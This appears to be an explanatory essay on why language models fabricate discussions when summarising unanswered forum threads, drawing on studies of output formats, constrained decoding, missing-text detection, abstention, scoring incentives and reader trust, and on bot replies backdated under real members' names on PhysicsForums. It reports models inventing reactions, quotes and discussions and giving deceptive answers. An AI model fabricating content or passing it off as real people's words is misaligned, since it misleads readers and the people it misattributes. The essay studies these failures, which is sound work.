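In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested whether the layout of an answer can by itself cause a model to invent people's reactions. The test used 40 social-media posts on subjects such as health, finance and parenting. Each came with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. A model could therefore describe what people were saying only by inventing it.

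Thirteen models received the same posts and the same question. Only the form of the answer changed:

1. In free text, the model answered in two to four sentences.
2. In the optional version, the model filled in named fields in JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs. Every field accepted a way out, either "insufficient evidence" or an empty value.
3. In the required version, the model had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative quote. No field accepted a way out.

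The table shows how often each model invented a reaction, ordered from the lowest rate in free text to the highest. The numbers in the open models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Model | Free text | Fields with a way out | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
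| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that format matters. It invented a reaction once in 40 attempts when writing prose, never when the fields allowed it to report no discussion, and in all 40 attempts when they didn't. Only the format changed, so it must have caused the difference. In one answer, the model described opinion as "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never received.

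For the other models, the format explains much less. Eleven of the thirteen invented a reaction more than half the time even in free text, where they could have written that the replies were missing, so removing the form would not have fixed most models. Averaged over all thirteen, the rate was 75% in free text, 77% with a way out and 85% with required fields. These averages may understate the effect of format, because a model that already fails 98% of the time can hardly get worse.

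Usman repeated the test with 20 customer-support tickets that gave details such as priority and previous contacts, but no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for the customer, such as "frustrated", on all 20 tickets, using a fixed list that left no room for a disclaimer. In the text fields, where it could add one, it invented complaints on three tickets and never invented a quote, writing instead that none was available.

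A digest entry is prose, so it resembles the quote field more than the sentiment field. On this evidence, a model like GPT-5.5 should usually write "nobody has replied" in a digest. A forum that asks the model to choose an "outcome" from "solved", "unsolved" and "debated" would run a much higher risk of an invented discussion.

The three Claude models invented nothing about the customers, even though Sonnet 4.6 had invented reactions to 90% of the social-media posts. Usman suggests that safety training may treat inventing one person's words as more harmful than describing a crowd. Usman also suggests that asking for a word-for-word quote may make the invention more obvious. "Some options were discussed" is a claim about an unnamed crowd, the kind Sonnet often invented.

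All of these results apply less well to unanswered threads, because the post with 870 replies had provoked a reaction and its counts showed it. It is more like a thread whose replies the software left out than one that nobody answered. For an unanswered thread, the model has to invent the people as well as their opinions, and Usman didn't test that.

### What happens when software enforces the form

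In the main experiment, models could still break the format by refusing in prose. Many applications prevent this with constrained decoding. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. With constrained decoding, the software removes the tokens that would break the required format and picks from the rest.

Suppose a sentiment field allows only "mixed", "positive" and "negative", and treat each word as one token. With invented numbers, the step could look like this:

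| Next word | Model's probability | After constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | 90% | removed |
| mixed | 6% | 60% |
| positive | 3% | 30% |
| negative | 1% | 10% |

The software divides each remaining probability by their total, 10%. The field will then most likely contain "mixed", and nothing in the output shows that the model had given "unknown" a 90% probability.

Usman tested five of the open models this way. When they had no option to report that there was no reaction, they invented one in 98% to 100% of trials. The method almost guaranteed this result, because the software had removed every accurate value from the sentiment field.

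Even when "insufficient evidence" was a permitted value, all five models invented a reaction in every trial. In about 200 trials, they never used that value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but they used it 12 times for the level of controversy. A typical output among those 12 called the reaction positive, listed three themes, quoted a reply that nobody wrote, and then gave "insufficient evidence" for controversy.

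Usman concludes that the models avoid the option when using it would mean giving no answer. The result shows that they could produce the phrase, but not why they used it so selectively. A large number of likes gives some evidence of a positive mood but little about whether people disagreed, so the models may have had less information for the controversy field.

A direct instruction didn't reliably prevent invention when fields were required, either. Usman told the models not to infer sentiment and to say when they had no data on reactions. In free text, with an earlier wording of the task, this reduced invention from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by leaving every field empty, and Opus 4.8 didn't invent anything with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, so the test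 could have missed a modest effect. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about 75%.

The wording of a task can have a similar effect even without fields to fill in. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a test in which models read medical reports that mentioned both a lung nodule and a collapsed lung. GPT-5 always reported the collapsed lung when the request was open, but never when the request concerned only the nodule. Opus 4.8 still mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases for the narrower request. A request for "topics discussed" could likewise lead a model to omit that nobody had replied, although this is not the same as inventing a discussion.

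### Why larger models didn't always resist

Larger models in the Claude family did not consistently invent less, which suggests that resisting the form isn't a matter of general ability. Haiku, the smallest of the three, refused to fill in the required fields in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't do so honestly. Sonnet, the middle model, invented content for them in 90% of trials. Opus, the largest, refused in 39 of 53 trials and invented a reaction in 13%.

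The nine open models add little to this comparison. With required fields, all of them reached 100%, so the rate did not vary with size. In free text, Gemma 4 e4B, a fairly small model, had the lowest rate, and Phi-4 did worse than Mistral, which is half its size.

Usman argues that resistance comes from training choices. This is a reasonable inference, but Usman had no access to the models' training and couldn't compare two versions of one model that differed only in their training. The medical test also supports the inference, since whether a model mentioned the collapsed lung depended more on its family than on its size.

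Refusal can also break software, because a program that expects JSON will usually fail if it receives an apology in prose. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer a model that always fills in the requested fields. On the support tickets, Opus compromised by returning valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program could read that, though it would still need code to handle it.

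### Why missing text is hard to detect

A model can only report that nobody replied if it detects the absence of replies. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models detect missing text in a simple setting. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and was asked which lines were missing. For poems, the prompt presented the shorter version as a student's recitation from memory.

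The benchmark has 4,302 such tasks, based on poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of listed lines that were really missing (precision) with the share of missing lines that the model listed (recall):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight lines, six of which are really missing, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 67%. A program that compares the two documents line by line would score 100%. The models did much worse, as this selection from the 14 shows.

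| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

The same kind of model is very good at finding text that shouldn't be there. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. On average, scores were 56.9% lower when lines were deleted.

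Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which most language models draw on earlier text. For each token it processes, the model computes a query and compares it with a key belonging to each token in view. The better the match, the more weight that token receives. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight of token *i* is

```
weight(i) = exp(query · key(i)) / sum over all tokens j of exp(query · key(j))
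```

Attention weights always add up to 1, so the model can only attend to tokens that exist. A deleted line has no tokens, so it has no key for a query to match. The model has to infer the gap from the lines on either side.

To test this idea, the researchers put the marker "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. A row of ten underscores helped, but less. This is consistent with the attention account but doesn't prove it, because a marker would make the task easier for almost any reader. Even with markers, Claude scored only 64.9 on code changes, so missing keys can't be the only problem.

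When a thread has no replies, the text given to the summariser contains no token marking their absence. A line such as "replies: 0" would give the model something to attend to, but without it, the model can still attend to the many tokens about suggestions and fixes in the surrounding threads. That would fit Belem and colleagues' finding that models abstained less often as the number of documents grew.

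The comparison is imperfect. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the model had the complete original to compare with, which a summariser never has. But it also had to find the exact lines missing from documents of up to 1,000 lines, which should be far harder than noticing that a thread contains only one post.

### Have newer models improved?

The scores above are from 2025. The official AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, gives the same number of tested models and the same top average of 71.2, so it doesn't show how newer models would do.

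In tests closer to everyday work, models still detect what is present much better than what is absent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. It measured how often a model scored a note with a single error below an otherwise identical correct note, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight setups, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the request didn't solve the problem. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, because each check then concerned a specific fact.

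Models have a similar problem with pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 452 pictures from which an essential part of an object had been erased. On average, the models reported that the part was not visible 50.6% of the time. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so 70.1% of the time.

### Evidence that models often have the signal

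Models sometimes answer even when their internal state indicates that they shouldn't, so poor detection can't explain every invented answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For some test questions, the researchers withheld the supporting document.

Just before a model writes its first token, every possible token has a score. Nguyen and colleagues compared the best score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", with the best score among all the others:

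```
margin = best score for starting an answer − best score for starting an abstention
```

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions in every combination of model and question set, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

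The researchers traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model's total. Some in earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, while others in later layers pushed it towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the result. When the researchers trained a small classifier to read these components directly, it made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did.

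Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge, but their results only partly support that. A randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. That is well above chance but far from perfect, so in some of the 27% the model may have had no useful signal to act on.

A simpler experiment provides stronger evidence that poor detection isn't the main cause. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), models received reference material that covered only some parts of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. Adding one sentence that told it to stay within the material reduced this to zero without making it withhold answers the material supported. The model could hardly have done that if it couldn't tell which parts were covered.

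### What training rewards

Language models learn to continue text during pretraining, the first stage of training. People seldom write a recap of a thread that nobody answered, so most thread summaries in the training data probably describe real exchanges, and "no definitive solution" is a natural way to end such a summary. A model that has learned how these summaries usually read would assign a high probability to the sentence in Discourse's digest. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted how many thread summaries in training data describe unanswered threads.

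Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason why pretraining produces false statements even when the training text contains no errors. They imagine sorting statements into valid and invalid ones by using the probability that the model gives each statement. Generating only valid statements is at least as hard as this sorting task, and the two error rates are related roughly as follows:

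```
rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − small corrections
```

A model can't tell whether a fact that follows no pattern, such as a person's birthday, is correct unless it has seen that fact in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This part of the theory doesn't fit an unanswered thread well, because the model doesn't need to remember whether anyone replied. Another cause that Kalai and colleagues list fits better: a prompt that differs a lot from the training data. A request to summarise a discussion, followed by a single post, is probably such a prompt.

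Developers then train the model further to make it more useful and accurate, which should reduce such errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, the errors persist because most tests of language models are scored like an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are

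```
guess:   p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
abstain: 0
```

Guessing has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, the expected score of a guess is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if more than | Expected score when 30% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
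|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% sure | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −6.00 | −1.00 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer with some invented details. Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing tests but adding a penalty for wrong answers and stating it in each question.

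The version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment. Four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions, first normally and then with a safeguard that had them answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. But when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern.

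This shows that ordinary scoring makes a useful safeguard look bad, but not that developers have rejected safeguards for that reason. Kalai and colleagues' own example suggests that developers don't always reject them. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, even though the older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy while getting more than three quarters of the questions wrong.

Experiments that change the reward give more direct support. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B with a reward that gave full marks for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. The model had rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer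 In Large Language Models* (2026), adjusting the reward for "I don't know" also changed the balance between accuracy and invention. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, and deceptive answers about a broken browser then fell sharply, which is consistent with these results.

### Objections to the scoring argument

The proposal to state penalties assumes that models can act on them. In Kalai and colleagues' own experiment, they did so only partly. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 their scores without the safeguard were negative, so they would have done better by never answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models under stated scoring rules. As its title indicates, a model that sometimes abstains isn't necessarily following the threshold it was given. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely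 state how confident they want a model to be. Forum prompts rarely include this either.

The argument has a more serious problem with unanswered threads. "Nobody has replied" is a claim that can be right or wrong, so it isn't an abstention in Kalai and colleagues' sense. If the thread has no replies, a grader who checked would give that summary full marks and an invented discussion none. A model that had detected that there were no replies would therefore gain nothing by guessing, even under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

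The arithmetic matters only if the model is unsure whether replies exist, for instance because the software might have left them out. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that there was a discussion. Reporting a discussion would earn 0.3 on average, and reporting that nobody replied would earn 0.7. Only the most cautious summary, which describes the question and makes no claim about replies, might earn nothing. Strictly applied, the argument implies that a model will guess, but usually correctly.

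Training could reward an invented discussion if graders can't or don't check the thread. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which replace human raters in scoring answers during training. If a reward model gives higher scores to long and confident answers, training will favour detailed inventions. This probably describes summarisation better than the comparison with an exam does, because a summary rarely has a single correct answer. A grader who hasn't opened the thread could take "Some options were discussed but no definitive solution" for a finished summary and "nobody has replied" for a lack of effort.

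### Which explanation fits best?

The request's wording and any required fields together probably predict the error best. Discourse's request presupposed a discussion, and the reported line supplies one, along with an outcome. In other tasks, a one-sentence instruction on how to handle missing material removed most inventions in free text, which suggests that the model can detect the gap. But the request alone can't explain the error, because the same digests also contained entries that only described a question.

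Training better explains why models respond so differently to the same request, but it predicts little in advance, since almost any behaviour can be attributed to training afterwards. Poor detection probably matters most in long digests and is a less convincing explanation when the software sends a single short post.

An experiment could separate the three by summarising the same few hundred unanswered threads several times and changing one thing at a time. The explanations predict different results:

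| Change | If the request is to blame | If detection is to blame | If training is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove wording and fields that assume a discussion | Large fall in inventions | Little change | Little change |
| Add "replies: 0" to each thread | Little change | Large fall | Little change |
| Train the same model to report absences, leaving the prompt alone | Little change | Little change | Large fall |

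The experiment would need an equal number of threads with real discussions, so that a model couldn't do well by always reporting no replies. It should also present each thread both alone and inside a digest. In a separate request with the same input, the researchers should ask the model how many people replied. If it answers "none" about a thread for which it invented a discussion, it could detect the absence of replies, and the fault lies in the request or the training. But the question might prompt the model to check for replies, so a correct answer would show only that it can detect their absence when asked.

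## Why does the wording hide the error from readers?

Readers use a digest to avoid opening every thread, so they need a reason to suspect a particular entry before they check it. "Some options were discussed but no definitive solution" gives them no reason to open the thread, where they would see that nobody replied.

The member who reported the line in *Daily Summary Feedback* wrote that the bot "confidently states" it. That description is accurate even though the line ends by admitting failure, because the line expresses doubt only about the solution, not about the discussion.

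### Four summaries of one thread

Take the invented thread from earlier, in which a member's images broke after restoring a backup and nobody replied. A summariser could describe it in at least four ways. (A hedge is a word or phrase that expresses doubt.)

| Version | Entry | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Specific and false | "maria_k suggested rebuilding all posts, but the images stayed broken." | Whether maria_k posted in the thread, whether anyone mentioned rebuilding, and whether the member tried it |
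| Vague and false | "Some options were discussed but no definitive solution." | Only whether the thread has replies |
| Hedged and false | "Members seem to have discussed some options, though it is unclear whether any worked." | Only whether the thread has replies, but "seem" is a hint to look |
| Correct | "A member asked how to get images back after restoring a backup. Nobody had replied by 21:00 UTC." | Whether the thread has any replies from before 21:00 |

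Readers could notice the error in the specific version without setting out to check it. If maria_k reads the digest, she will know she never wrote that, and an experienced administrator may realise that rebuilding posts wouldn't restore missing files. The vague version includes no name or remedy that could alert them. It would also be true of many answered threads on a support forum, so it doesn't conflict with anything a regular reader knows.

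Discourse's digests use similar wording but give details. An entry in *日次サマリー(UTC午前5時)*, the Japanese version of the thread where the digests appear, describes a user who wanted to download content from a forum, then says, "Various options were discussed, including exporting user data and using backup features." A reader can check the user's thread for both options. Without the part after the comma, the sentence would be almost the same as the false one. Regular readers have seen this phrasing before, so they could easily mistake the false line for a shortened account of a real exchange.

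### Doubt about the wrong thing

A hedge can greatly change readers' behaviour when it applies to the claim they have to judge. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people saw answers to trivia questions and could either rely on them or look up the answer themselves. They relied on 88% of answers that began "I'm sure it's", 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and none that began "My answer is not definitive, maybe it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap between the extremes is far too large to be chance.

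The digest also used the word "definitive", but to describe the members' solution, not its own account. A hedge on the doubtful claim would have read something like "I'm not sure whether anyone replied". Hedging the outcome may even have made the sentence more believable, because a writer who reports that no solution emerged appears to have read the thread to the end. This effect is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

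*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of hedge in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". Everyone could follow links or search the internet.

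| What participants saw | Participants | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with a first-person hedge | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with an impersonal hedge | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could have been chance, but the two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly from each other. Neither fully protected people from wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 64.7% of the time without access to it, 33.0% after seeing unhedged answers, and 52.0% after seeing answers with a first-person hedge.

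"No definitive solution" is an impersonal hedge, and a study by Kim and colleagues suggests how readers might interpret it. They asked participants why the system had expressed uncertainty. Of those who saw impersonal hedges, 51.5% thought the question was hard or that the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information. Only 7.4% blamed the system's limitations, compared with 20.7% of those who saw first-person hedges. A digest reader would probably also take the doubt as a sign of a difficult problem, not as a reason to distrust the digest.

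### How well readers can judge an answer from its wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much readers can learn from a model's prose alone. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

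They then worked out how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement would give 1. The three models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the readers scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers.

In a second experiment with 179 people, longer explanations increased readers' confidence without helping them to recognise wrong answers. Specific falsehoods give readers more to check, but the extra detail may also make those who don't check more confident. A vague entry may not be the most convincing, but readers are the least likely to notice its error by chance.

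Readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence, although their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this match by analysing only the cases in which, for example, "I am not sure" accompanied an answer with a low confidence score. The approach also depends on how well the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks.

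The models in these experiments are old, but a larger and more recent test had similar results with readers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers contained serious mistakes, such as watering a snake plant every day. Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63.

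Some participants also saw an indicator of the chatbot's confidence. On average, they rated answers marked high-confidence 3.77 and those marked low-confidence 3.62. Adding a confidence score to each digest entry would therefore probably change little, and readers might misunderstand it. One person interviewed for the study thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer.

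Participants could not tell from the screenshot that an answer was wrong, but they cared about accuracy once they knew. When the researchers revealed the error, trust among those who had seen a confidence indicator fell by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale.

Readers could check the summary against the thread. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 AI users, almost 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Respondents were divided on whether they checked only when something seemed obviously false, with an average of 3.12 out of 5. Readers who do check only then would never check a digest entry that is plausible and vague.

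People may also check less than they report. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on reading the linked sources themselves, but they had opened a link for only about a third. One participant said that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right. A digest reader who checked only the title would see something like "Images broken after restoring a backup", which fits both the false summary and the correct one.

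### Do summaries lose the doubts in their source?

An unanswered question leaves the answer uncertain, so it matters whether models preserve uncertainty when they rewrite text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged which version of each sentence expressed more certainty. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgements matched the human raters' consensus better than a typical individual rater's did.

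When the models rewrote scientific findings as news, a judge found that they changed the level of certainty in 44% to 75% of cases, compared with 24% for news versions written by people. When asked only to paraphrase scientific sentences, the models still changed it in 37.5% to 64% of cases. Most models made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as less certain. The bias was stronger for whole documents, including summaries. Across 500 academic abstracts, increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, but human raters didn't validate that part of the method.

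Models sometimes hedge more than the source does, though overstatement is more common. One of the five models, Llama 3.3, reduced the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it increased it.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models and found a related problem. Many summaries turned a result about the people in one study into a general statement, such as "parental warmth is protective". The odds of such a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same articles. Asking the models for accuracy almost doubled the odds compared with a plain request for a summary.

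The two studies differ on whether reducing randomness helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion at temperature 0, while Belem and colleagues found more distorted certainty when the model always chose its most probable word. They measured different things, so both results could be right. The digest ran at a temperature near 0, but we can't clearly predict from these results how that affected its wording.

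A larger obstacle to applying this work to an unanswered thread is that both teams compared claims in the output with corresponding claims in the source, and an invented discussion has no counterpart in the opening post. The studies show that models often state things more firmly than their sources do, but not how often a model adds a cautious ending to an event it has made up.

### Why a general warning doesn't identify the false line

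Discourse gave its readers an unusually frank warning. The opening post of the digest thread, as translated in *日次サマリー(UTC午前5時)*, says that AI hallucinates and tells readers not to take everything as true because a few lies have probably slipped in. But the digests follow as replies that don't repeat the warning, so someone who goes straight to the latest digest may never see it.

Even a reader who has seen the warning can't tell from it which entry is false. Suppose a digest has 25 entries and one describes an invented discussion. A reader who knows this but has no further clue must open threads at random:

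```
average number of threads opened to find the false entry = (25 + 1) / 2 = 13
```

Few people would do that for a daily summary. The alternative is to trust every entry slightly less, even though 24 are true and only one is false.

A general warning can still help if readers have some other way to tell true from false. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people each saw 18 questions with answers that were genuine, slightly false or very false. About half also saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. This group rated both kinds of false answer as less accurate than the other participants did, but the two groups' ratings of genuine answers didn't differ significantly.

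The effect was small, and the warning didn't make people significantly less willing to share false answers. Errors were also easier to spot in the test than in a digest, because Nahar and colleagues asked participants to judge accuracy and many of the false answers were absurd. One changed the word "white" to "a brilliant shade of neon green". General knowledge can make a reader doubt that, but it can't show whether a particular thread has replies.

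Other results are less favourable. In the preregistered study *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A banner kept above the conversation throughout didn't significantly change their perceptions of the chatbot, compared with no label, when it disclosed only that they were using AI. More explicit warnings about flattery made people see the chatbot as less objective, but had little effect on how far its advice influenced them.

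*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to AI errors and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it covers, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims.

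Repetition may weaken such warnings further. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers in finance and medicine, notes that the same standard text often accompanies many different kinds of AI response. Readers then have no reason to take it more seriously when it matters. Moving Discourse's warning into every digest would make it easier to find but also repeat it three times a day above mostly accurate entries.

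More specific information seems to work better, though the evidence is limited. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people detected more errors in three kinds of task when they were told where the AI tended to fail. The review's list of cues that have changed behaviour also includes explicit statements that no source data exist. A digest could do the same by showing "no replies" beside the entry. A reader who saw that next to "Some options were discussed" would spot the contradiction without opening the thread.

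### An unanswered question that looks dealt with

When readers miss the error, some questions probably stay unanswered for longer. This is an inference, as nobody seems to have tested it on a forum.

Support forums depend on members choosing which questions to answer. A volunteer who reads "Nobody has replied yet" knows that even a basic suggestion would help, but one who reads "Some options were discussed" may assume that others have already tried the obvious remedies and only a hard problem remains. Staff who use the digest to find neglected questions could pass over the thread for the same reason. The member who asked wouldn't know why their question was overlooked unless they also read the digest.

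The error matters most when volunteers rely on the digest to find questions, because the false entry may be the only thing they read about a question. If they browse the list of new threads instead, they can see the reply count, and the digest will do little damage.

Two findings make this more plausible but don't prove it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no AI answers said they had searched the internet themselves for 92.9% of the questions, compared with 19.1% for those who saw unhedged AI answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice admit ignorance less often, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. In both cases, an answer on the screen made a question seem more settled than it was. But the participants were answering questions themselves, not deciding whether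 a stranger still needed help.

A false entry can also lead someone to visit the thread and post, as it did with the member wrongly credited in early 2024. But that entry caught the member's attention by naming them, which a vague entry can't do.

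## What happens when fabricated summaries stay in a forum's archive?

A summary on a thread's own page can stay there for years, while few people go back to an old daily digest. People who arrive from a search engine may read the summary first, and other programs may copy from it. The best-documented case is PhysicsForums, a science forum founded in 2001. Machine-written summaries, FAQs and replies were added to its old threads, and the model apparently based some of these on other machine-written text on the same page.

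### What the owner was trying to fix

Long before PhysicsForums used AI, it had about 25,000 unanswered threads, according to Bernhardt's *Need your help with a collection of 0 reply threads*, apparently from 2022. He had just stopped Google from indexing them because they were rarely good search results. Some still attracted visitors, so he picked 500 and asked the forum's experts to give each a helpful reply, which would make it visible to Google again. Many of the questions were over ten years old, and several experts wanted to delete the threads instead. Bernhardt replied that the answers were for people searching the web, not for the members who had asked.

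He later turned to language models. In Bernhardt's *Official Response to "Allegations of AI misuse in PF"*, an apology from 2025, he confirmed three experiments. He had meant them to counter declining engagement by adding value to "thin threads", especially those with no replies:

1. a summary of the discussion, above the opening post
2. an FAQ on the thread's topic, at the bottom of the page
3. bot replies to old threads that had no replies

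The first experiment therefore favoured threads with little or no discussion to summarise. The third experiment would also have made threads eligible for Google again if the 2022 rule still applied, but Bernhardt didn't give that as a reason.

Integral's *No Physics Homework/Coursework Questions Here* is a staff notice about where to post homework questions. In a copy from September 2024, the early AI summary above it describes an "expert" who can't answer such questions and specialises in "summarizing content". Nobody in the thread fits that description. The forum's instructions probably described the model as an expert summariser, and the model described itself instead of the thread.

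### How outsiders found the backdated replies

The bot replies carried old dates and the names of real members. In November 2024, a member noticed a 2022 post from an account whose owner had last logged in ten years earlier, but people in that thread attributed it to a database error. In January 2025, two bloggers worked out how widespread the bot replies were in Hall of Dreams' *PhysicsForums and the Dead Internet Theory*.

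Their method relied on the forum's numbering. PhysicsForums gives each new post the next number in a single sequence, so a higher number should mean a later date. A post inserted afterwards under an old date breaks that order, as in this invented example:

| Post number | Date shown |
|---|---|
| 7,000,001 | February 3, 2024 |
| 7,000,002 | June 12, 2007 |
| 7,000,003 | February 3, 2024 |

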